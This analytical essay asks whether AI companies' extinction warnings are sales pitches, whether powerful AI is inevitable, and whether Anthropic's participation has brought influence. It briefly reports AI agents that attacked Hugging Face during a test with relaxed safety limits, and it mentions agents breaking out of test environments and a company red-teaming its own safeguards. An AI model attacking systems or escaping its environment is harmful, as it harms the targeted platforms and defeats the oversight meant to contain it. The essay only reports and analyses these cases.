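The science writer Philip Ball asked in Prospect why a junior researcher's posts had such an impact when their claims were years old. He blames the industry for setting the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Ball thinks the companies exploited this myth ruthlessly but have also come to believe it, so he is accusing them more of self-deception than of lying.

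Richard Seymour went further on September 16 in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). According to the article's introduction, insiders who warn of extinction mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarizes his reasoning, which uses Vinsel's term. Seymour argues that the danger gives the companies an excuse to race, because they can always say that less careful rivals would overtake them if they slowed down. He also denies that a language model can have intentions or a lasting will. In his view, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did what OpenAI had set them up to do, with some safety restrictions relaxed for the test.

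Seymour is right that Anthropic's version of the participation argument depends on AI being dangerous. If carelessness would do little harm, a careful company has no special reason to build AI. But this doesn't show that anyone invented the danger, just as firefighters don't invent the risk of fire when they cite it to defend their budget.

### Whether insiders mean it

A commentary in The Wire, an Indian news site, suggests that AI companies have a motive for bad faith, because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with the harm they are already causing. This explains why an executive might prefer to talk about extinction, but it is weak evidence that the executive doesn't believe the risk is real.

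The history of the warnings counts against the idea that companies made them up to sell products. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls being fascinated but unconvinced when he heard the same fears from Bostrom and his small group of followers just over a decade ago, when AI was barely present in the culture. In 2016, years before ChatGPT, Sam Altman told the New Yorker that he had guns, gold and gas masks to prepare for disasters, including an attack by AI.

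Many people who warn of catastrophe have no AI company to promote, or have left one. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement that year alongside AI executives. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of about 800 published AI researchers, in which about a third put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. Researchers may gain some prestige when their field seems important, but most would gain much less than a chief executive.

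Some people in the industry reject the warnings. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, complain that critics say their work will destroy the world but offer no standard argument for them to answer. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Vinsel's essay an "excellent paper" (LeCun, 2023). It would be odd for so many builders to argue against predictions of extinction if those predictions were obviously good for business.

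Most of the warnings are therefore probably not made in bad faith, although some individuals may exaggerate. Selection bias is harder to rule out, because a company that describes AI as very dangerous and itself as unusually careful will attract people who believe both claims. Those people can all be sincere and still share a mistaken belief that benefits their employer.

### What investors pay for

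The economics writer Noah Smith thinks warning of extinction is a terrible sales pitch. He imagines a door-to-door salesman whose microwave will leave his customers unable to work and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. The 2% comes from Altman and the 25% from Dario Amodei, whose figure covers outcomes that go "really, really badly" as well as extinction.

Smith's salesman is talking to a household, but investors may hear the pitch differently. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), says investors are buying the promise that AI will replace workers, with the employer keeping half of each worker's salary and the AI company taking the other half. The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) attributes the overinvestment in AI to promises that superintelligence is near and will bring abundance. If they are right, these promises attract investment without warnings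 of extinction. The critics can answer that such warnings make the promises more believable, because people who boast about their technology sound more credible when they seem frightened of it.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues looked for evidence that warnings raise investment and found none. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, as warnings became more common. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both trends, since it showed investors a product and gave worried people a new reason for concern. Uuk has an interest in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, but readers can judge the ChatGPT explanation for themselves.

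The events of 2026 offer a rough test. In September, Axios reported that the laboratories were in "full panic" about public opinion and feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI. Two months later, Anthropic's shares opened well above their offer price, so talk of extinction by two of its researchers plainly hadn't scared off investors. But the company's rapidly growing revenue is enough to explain their interest. Share prices then fell, partly because investors expected tighter regulation, which the warnings had made more likely.

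Alarm can harm companies in other ways. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the suspect had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. The attack makes it less plausible that the warnings are a deliberate marketing strategy, though it does not prove that they hurt companies more than they help.

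### Attention to present harms

Seymour and Ball both think that fear of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Branko Marcetic made a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), published a week after Seymour's article. Marcetic also argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready.

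Political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

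The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the prose similar. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Only Study 3 used all three ratings.

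As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
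| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would fall below 0.05 on average.

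Six of the seven changes are increases, and only one of those is statistically clear. The seventh, a drop in the impact rating in Study 2, just missed the usual threshold for significance. This drop is the best hint of distraction in the data, but it did not reappear in the larger Study 3. It may have been chance, or related to the British participants, whom Study 3 left out. Throughout, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

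The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants answered soon after reading a few headlines. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas newspapers and legislatures have limited space and time. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

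The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that the experiments count against the idea that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals, but leaves open whether such warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

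There is less evidence on experts and officials. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by concentrated power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The experts had evidently not all come to focus on one risk, but nobody knows how they would have answered without years of talk about extinction.

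Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Joe Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that officials can respond to present harms while people are warning about extinction, but they do not show whether officials would have done more without those warnings.

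Critics have accused Senator Bernie Sanders of being distracted by AI's existential threat. Bender and Hanna devoted a May 2026 podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to his panel on the subject, and the episode's description calls the panel the latest stop in his "descent into doomerism". But Sanders had also proposed a moratorium on data centers, which is one of the hype critics' main causes. The panel may have taken time from a hearing on something else, but he had not dropped the data center issue to pursue existential risk.

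### Marcus's "own goal"

Gary Marcus's argument in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026) doesn't require anyone to have lied. He says many existential-risk advocates wanted to slow AI down but sped it up by insisting that AGI was near. In his view, they gave the companies free publicity and contributed to the White House's belief that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

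He had drafted the argument in the summer of 2025, and when he read a similar essay by Casey Mock, he regretted not publishing his own. Mock complained that advocates had assumed politicians would respond sensibly to careful arguments. In his view, the advocates had spent years warning about AI that disobeys its makers without considering what the officials then running the US government would do with a technology said to be so important.

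The main example is Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary. Amodei had refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or autonomous drones without a human in control. Hegseth rejected these limits and made a deal with Altman, on terms Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus fears that unreliable models could escalate a war by accident. He also worries that if the alarm proves premature, nobody will listen when real AGI arrives.

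This argument has a plausible mechanism. A warning contains two claims, that AI will soon be very powerful and that its makers may be unable to control it. An official who believes only the first has a reason to speed up AI development, and one who believes both may still do so for fear that China will get there first. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the related argument that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations.

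Marcus offers little evidence, however, that the advocates persuaded Hegseth, and says only that hype was "perhaps in part" responsible. Officials had other reasons to think AI important, including the products themselves and the companies' promises of growth. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse*, observes that policymakers of all parties now assume AI will reshape the economy, a belief they could hold without having heard warnings of extinction. And the warnings of September 2026 pushed some officials toward caution. Senator Ted Cruz, one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that AI needs guardrails.

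How much blame the advocates deserve also depends on whether they were wrong. If AGI is near, governments would soon have noticed anyway, and an early warning gave everyone more time to prepare. In his draft, Marcus dismissed timelines of two to three years because language models still failed at simple tasks such as telling time. But he also wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human technologists except in menial work such as "autocomplete for coding". That claim was much harder to defend a year later, when many programmers were supervising agents that wrote whole programs.

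The long history of the warnings makes the accusation of bad faith less likely to be true, but it also supports Marcus's argument on this point. People who feared AI went on to found and staff some of the companies building it. In that sense, sincere warnings helped create the industry, whatever effect they had on Hegseth.

### What a motive can prove

A motive to say something is a reason to give a statement less weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

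odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. If insiders would issue a warning with 80% probability whether or not the danger were real, the warning is not evidence either way and the estimate stays at 5%. If they would warn with 80% probability when the danger is real and 40% when it isn't, the odds double and the estimate rises to about 9.5%. The warning should lower the estimate only if insiders are more likely to give it when there is no danger.

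Coxon's warning deserves more weight than a chief executive's because he resigned, which makes it less likely that he was trying to sell anything. Resigning shows that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. His warning and Hubinger's also count for less than two independent warnings would, because both men worked at the same company and probably relied on much of the same evidence.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) explains belief in doom by looking at society instead of individual motives. It lists earlier predictions that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming would destroy civilization, and concludes that the demand for such apocalypses far exceeds the supply. But it accepts that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately. The list is also less reassuring than it looks, since nobody would survive to record a correct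 prediction of human extinction.

Some critics of the industry find the charge that such warnings are advertising inadequate for a different reason. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer worry that calling AI a scam, or calling its doomsayers advertisers, does little to explain what is happening while AI is already contributing to a jobs crisis and revoked visas.

People who dismiss the warnings can have motives too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserve full attention. Hype critics often say the same, but Meta also had a commercial reason to oppose laws restricting powerful models. A critic who would not reject Clegg's argument because of his employer should not reject Hubinger's on those grounds either.

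The test applies equally to the builders' promises. Amodei's essay describes the good AI could do, Andreessen hopes for new cures, and Hoffman predicts that people will gain agency. All three men sell or invest in the products they are describing. A promised cure is a more obvious sales pitch than a warning of extinction, so anyone who discounts the warning because of who makes it should discount the promise at least as much. Outsiders can check some promises and some warnings regardless of who makes them. A clinical trial can show whether an AI-designed drug works, and independent testers can show whether an agent breaks out of its test environment.

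## Whether powerful AI will be built regardless

The participation argument depends on the premise that powerful AI will be built regardless. If one company could prevent or greatly delay a dangerous technology by withdrawing, it would be hard to justify staying to steer it.

### What "regardless" can mean

Someone who calls powerful AI inevitable may be making any of three claims:

- Somebody will build it eventually.
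- Somebody will build it soon.
- If one company or researcher drops out, this makes no difference to when or how it arrives.

Marcus accepts that AGI will come eventually but denies that it will come soon. People often give evidence that powerful AI will arrive eventually and conclude that dropping out of the race to build it is pointless, which doesn't follow.

Suppose five laboratories work independently, each with a constant chance of success every year, and each would take 20 years on average alone. One of them will eventually succeed, and the average wait for the first success is 20 ÷ 5, or four years. If one laboratory closes, the average wait becomes 20 ÷ 4, or five years, so the closure delays an inevitable technology by a year. But if the other four take over its staff and investors and each become 25% faster, the average wait returns to four years. Karnofsky expects something close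 to this if Anthropic leaves the race. Even if AI is inevitable, whether he is right depends on where Anthropic's staff and investors would go.

People who defend taking part in AI development can't fully accept the last claim on the list, because their argument depends on a careful company's participation changing how AI arrives.

### Mechanize's case

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, defend the boldest version of the view that powerful AI is inevitable. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the bottom.

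Their main evidence is that inventors who have never heard of each other often invent the same thing at nearly the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminum. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In *Convergence*, Kelly (2010) had already inferred from such coincidences that if history could start again, very similar inventions should appear in a very similar order. Barnett and his co-founders think AI fits the pattern. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

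Barnett and colleagues also argue from economic pressure. A worker with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room she is in, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. In their view, companies that replace workers will therefore outcompete companies that only give them better tools, and a country that refuses AI will fall behind the rest. They accept that governments restricted nuclear power, but point out that coal and gas could do the same job. They expect restraint to fail when a technology has no substitute and offers a quick, overwhelming advantage.

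The simultaneous inventions are good evidence that lone inventors matter little. Von Ohain's engine would have run even if Whittle had never worked on his. But a list of inventions leaves out technologies that nobody developed, or that people developed long after they could have. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) uses this example to argue that economic forces are weaker than people assume.

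In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who runs an AI startup, names Mechanize's view after the Calvinist doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Barnett and his co-founders list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations all made. Drago answers that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts. He also complains that no example could prove Mechanize wrong, because whenever people leave a technology unused, its founders can say that the advantage was too small or that not enough time has passed. They do say this about human cloning, which they expect to take decades or centuries to give any country an edge. Their caution about cloning is reasonable, but it leaves very few possible counterexamples to their view.

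Mechanize's essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable". The advertisement makes sense only if a few more engineers can bring automation forward, so the founders evidently believe that individual choices can affect its timing. They also concede that delay may be possible. Their essay is best understood as arguing that someone will eventually automate the economy and, separately, that sooner is better.

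Drago suspects that they need to convince talented people that automation is inevitable because they need those people to build it. He points out that Meta reportedly offered a single AI researcher a billion dollars, which would be strange if the researcher were replaceable. The offer is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta may have been paying for an advantage over its rivals, and a researcher can be worth a great deal to one company without changing when the industry as a whole achieves automation.

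In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit raises a different objection, that humanity coordinates badly today but could get better at it. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but rejects Mechanize's conclusion, denying that this inevitability is what limits people's agency.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote her essay three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, mainly for people who feared AI but considered slowing it down unthinkable. She argues that people often restrain technology. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people worldwide a year. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their own experiments on recombinant DNA and then agreed on rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. China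 imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes. Countries with different cultures often reached similar rules without a treaty.

She also thinks that people who worry about AI treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Nuclear weapons show why that is a mistake. Barnett and his co-founders count them as a failure of restraint because many countries built them anyway, while Grace counts nonproliferation as an impressive success. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and dozens more could probably have built them. Treaties and pressure did a lot to influence which countries got them and when.

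The vaccine ban is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who wants to slow AI, since it is the kind of harmful caution that accelerationists complain about. Few of the technologies on Grace's list had companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them, as AI does. Comparing one success and one failure in more detail helps show which group AI resembles more.

Restraint has held so far for human cloning. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many governments banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone since. A doctor who wanted to try would need a laboratory, egg donors, surrogate mothers and colleagues willing to risk prison. The reward would be small, because most people who want a child can use ordinary fertility treatment.

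The US government tried to restrain the spread of strong encryption and failed. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a license. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials listen to encrypted calls. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, had released a free encryption program in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, foreign companies were willing to sell it, and the government had given up most of the controls by 2000.

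| Condition | Human cloning | Encryption in the 1990s | Training a frontier model | Copying a released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes | A clinic, specialists, donors and surrogates | A personal computer | Scarce chips, a huge data center and a rare team | A download |
| Reward for breaking the rules | Small and slow | Large and quick | Large and quick | Large and quick |
| Available substitutes | Fertility treatment | Nothing as secure | Weaker models | Other free models |
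| Can a government see it happening? | Often | Hardly ever | Usually, from chip sales and power use | Hardly ever |

Training a frontier model has physical requirements like those of cloning, so a government could probably find and stop a large training run. But the rewards are like those of encryption, so governments would face far more pressure not to intervene than they ever did over cloning. Once a company has published a model, restricting it is about as hopeless as restricting encryption was.

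Governments cannot always control a technology just because it requires physical equipment. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad, even though the machinery was hard to make and hide. A trained AI model would be easier for a thief to copy than a textile mill was.

### The race with China

People who think restraint will fail most often argue that China would keep building AI anyway. Grace examines this argument with a simple game. Two countries each own ten units of wealth, and each can spend one unit on building AI. A country that builds alone takes everything the other owns. But if either country builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. The table gives the average gain or loss for the country making the choice.

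| | Rival builds | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Abstain | −10 | 0 |

Each country does best by building powerful AI if the other builds it and abstaining if the other abstains. Two countries that trust each other can therefore both abstain, since neither gains by cheating. In an ordinary arms race, each country would build regardless of what the other did.

The result depends on p, the chance of catastrophe. If the rival abstains, building gives an average of 9 − 20p and abstaining gives 0, so building is better only if p is below 45%. If the rival builds, building gives −1 − 10p and abstaining gives −10, so building is better if p is below 90%. A country should therefore always build below 45%, never build above 90%, and copy its rival in between.

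Grace made up these numbers, in which the destruction of a country is only ten times worse than the cost of building AI. At a 50% risk, a country should then build if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will. If each country loses 100 units in a catastrophe instead of ten, it should build only if it is more than 92% sure. For people who think AI could destroy everything, racing therefore makes sense only if they are almost certain that others will build it, rather than if they think somebody probably will.

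This also makes precise the critics' charge that talk of inevitability helps to bring AI about. Under the second set of numbers, a government that is 70% sure its rival will build should hold back, but it should race if commentators persuade it that the rival is certain to build. Citizens can make the same kind of calculation. Tech Policy Press' *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* presents the argument that AI's spread is not inevitable if enough people refuse it, and someone who thinks nobody else will refuse has little reason to start. olivia.science's *Critical AI* calls on universities to oppose the idea of inevitability for this sort of reason. But denying that a rival will build is not enough to reassure a nervous government, which would want inspections or some other way to see what the rival is doing.

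Grace adds that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is well placed to propose that both slow down. In one of her more detailed models, a country faces a reckless rival and can divide its effort between speed and safety. The country does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first, because its rival gets half the benefit of its safety work. She claims little more than that the model shows the case for racing is less obvious than it feels.

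### How far behind the followers are

To test part of the claim that others would carry on, researchers can compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk found that nearly all the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Their lag behind closed models is therefore a rough measure of how soon China could match what American companies have today.

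Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three. A larger comparison, *How far behind are open models*, used 17 benchmarks and measured how many months passed between the first closed model to pass a given score and the first open one. The lag was about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. The lag was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. The private figure is probably more accurate, although faulty copies of the open models on the servers that testers rent may have inflated it.

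The gap also differs by field. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. In November 2026, however, an Israeli security firm tested how well seven models could find flaws planted in web applications, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came first, finding 93% of the flaws in every run. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* lists closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI among its competitors, but none from Anthropic. One firm's test with its own software is not enough to overturn the broader comparisons, but it suggests that followers can catch up sooner on particular tasks.

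Governments and companies can apparently lengthen the lag. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported in late November 2026 that the lag might reach nine months, up from an estimated three to six in September. The United States had tightened its rules on Asian data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had reportedly postponed releases. American companies had also made it harder to train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Several Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to it. The two estimates come from different sources, so they don't prove that the lag doubled or tripled in two months.

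China's lag is good evidence that one American company's withdrawal would delay AI very little, but weak evidence that the United States as a whole could not delay it much. If one company stopped, its American rivals would usually be closer behind than the Chinese laboratories, so the frontier might be delayed by only a few weeks or months. If all the American companies stopped, Chinese laboratories would probably need longer than the measured lag to pass the level the Americans had reached, because it is easier to reach a level that someone else has already shown to be possible, especially with the leader's answers to learn from.

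Competition also affects demand. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's strategy of focusing on frontier models may be losing ground to these cheaper models. If most businesses are content with a model that is several months old, halting work at the frontier would hurt them less than Mechanize's argument implies.

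### Uninventing AI and limiting the next model

Alice Cecile shares most of the critics' anger in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026). A programmer and former ecologist, she blames AI for surveillance, lost work, propaganda and carbon emissions. But she tells fellow AI haters that they can't uninvent it or boycott it out of existence, and can barely regulate it in any way that matters. She thinks such efforts might help but won't be enough. She writes that people must adapt, "even if we do not need to *adopt*", and fight over what comes next.

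Cecile is clearly right that AI cannot be uninvented, because thousands of people already have copies of capable models and no law could collect them all. Her pessimism about regulation is less well supported, because preventing someone from training a much larger model does not require erasing the knowledge of how to make current ones.

Some progressives want to use the physical requirements of training for this purpose. A writer in Common Dreams argues that ever more powerful AI is not inevitable, because it depends on advanced chips from very few suppliers and on data centers that need land, permits, water and electricity. Governments already track many of the chips for export controls. Training is also concentrated in a few companies. An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review cites a 2025 finding that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and their direct affiliates trained over 70% of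 the models that needed the most computation.

A column in The Progressive calls for a moratorium on new facilities and additional computing capacity for training the largest frontier models until there are enforceable standards for safety, environmental protection and transparency. Developers would need licenses and independent evaluations, and would be liable for preventable harm. The Common Dreams article argues that the demand should be precise and opposes an indiscriminate halt to every chip and data center. Both pieces support Bernie Sanders's call for a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence, which he discussed with American and Chinese experts at the US Capitol in April 2026.

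Local campaigns against data centers don't need such a law. Bella Caledonia's *The AI Backlash Is Real. And It’s Winning* (2026) compares them to a hundred small cuts in an engine's oil pipe, which together could make the engine seize up. But local refusals stop a data center that would serve hospitals as readily as one that would train a dangerous model.

A moratorium on training capacity has a related problem, since the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. A company could get a permit for a data center to run ordinary services and later use it for training. *Close the Gates* (2023) proposes a hard limit on the computation used in training, which would apply wherever the training took place. It argues that people could get nearly all the benefits they want from AI below the limit.

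But better training methods would weaken a fixed limit on training computation. In Epoch AI's data, training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the model scores 126 on the capability index. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, little more than a quarter as many, and scores 148. A limit set just below GPT-4's computation in 2023 would have allowed a far more capable model less than three years later, unless regulators had kept lowering it. Regulators could keep lowering the limit for a while, but each reduction would subject more companies and universities to the rules and make violations harder to detect.

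A moratorium in the United States alone would also use up part of the American lead. Companies paused some of their own training for short periods in 2026, but a year-long halt would exceed most estimates of that lead. Chip controls and the loss of American models to learn from could slow Chinese laboratories in the meantime. It is uncertain whether they would slow enough, so a treaty matters more to this plan than the permits do.

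## Whether taking part has brought influence

Even if powerful AI will arrive whatever any one company decides, the people who build it can defend their work by pointing to what they have changed. By December 2026, builders, their employees and their opponents each had a track record from years of trying to change the course of AI.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice these people face in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone who is unhappy with a company, a party or a government can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. But exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them, because the customers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to complain, switched first. However, a manager can safely ignore complaints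 from people who will obviously never leave.

Hirschman also discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues treated them as official doubters, so everyone could predict their objections and discount them. The worse the policy became, the more the doubters felt they had to stay to prevent something even worse. Nobody can completely leave an organization whose mistakes affect everyone. An engineer who quits a frontier laboratory still has to live with the AI it builds, which gives her a reason to keep criticizing the laboratory in public.

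People easily mistake access for influence. One can test a claim of influence by asking what changed, whether anyone can enforce the change, and whether the group claiming credit plausibly caused it.

### A pledge to pause

Anthropic's best claim to have changed its industry is the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels for labs that handle germs, and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or release if a model became dangerous enough for the next level before that level's safeguards were ready. OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, three months later. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and that month 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write similar policies.

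Anthropic's rivals had other reasons to adopt similar policies. The research group that became METR had developed the idea and was urging every laboratory to take it up, and the British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic's example probably led rivals to adopt their policies sooner and gave them something to copy, but they might well have done so without it.

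In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its general pledge to pause when safeguards were not ready. It would no longer hold back on its own unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is the participation argument again, and it is awkward here because Anthropic used the same premise to justify both joining the race and dropping its promise to pause.

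In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes risk reports and a list of dated safety goals, and it archives the finished goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One goal, set in February 2026, was that by January 2027 Anthropic would find ways around its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties the company had run since April. This looks like real progress, though the company chose the goal, the deadline and the method of judging success, and missing the goal would not have obliged it to stop anything.

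### Retreat and lobbying

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics share its fears. They say that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen both left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier and would release only models that rivals had already matched. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its competitors' models. Some employees have answered that holding back was the company's strategy for a while and never a formal commitment. Outsiders can't check a private assurance, which is a good reason to rely only on written ones, though the pause pledge was in writing.

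The same critics accuse Anthropic of lobbying against strong laws. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have let the state act against a developer before a catastrophe occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to remove that power and a proposed new agency. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic requested, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The critics also point out that Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, publicly criticized New York's RAISE Act in 2025.

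In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei answers that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He says the company helped pass SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Now that the dangers are clearer, he wants rules like those for aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model that failed.

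This is a reasonable account of why early laws are hard to write, and Amodei cites Collingridge's dilemma to support it. But Collingridge also warned that control becomes harder while everyone waits for evidence, and Amodei himself worries that policymakers' recent steps are at least a year late. Anthropic asked for weaker powers in 2024, so it bears a little of the responsibility for the delay, although Newsom might have vetoed the stronger bill too.

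### The Pentagon dispute

The quarrel with Pete Hegseth that Marcus described escalated in February 2026, when Hegseth demanded that the military be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had a defense contract worth up to $200 million but refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California suspended the measures in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

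OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Defenders of participation predict this outcome when a careful company walks away. It is also evidence against Anthropic's influence over the military, which changed supplier. But the refusal shows that Anthropic would risk losing a large customer and fighting the government to keep a limit.

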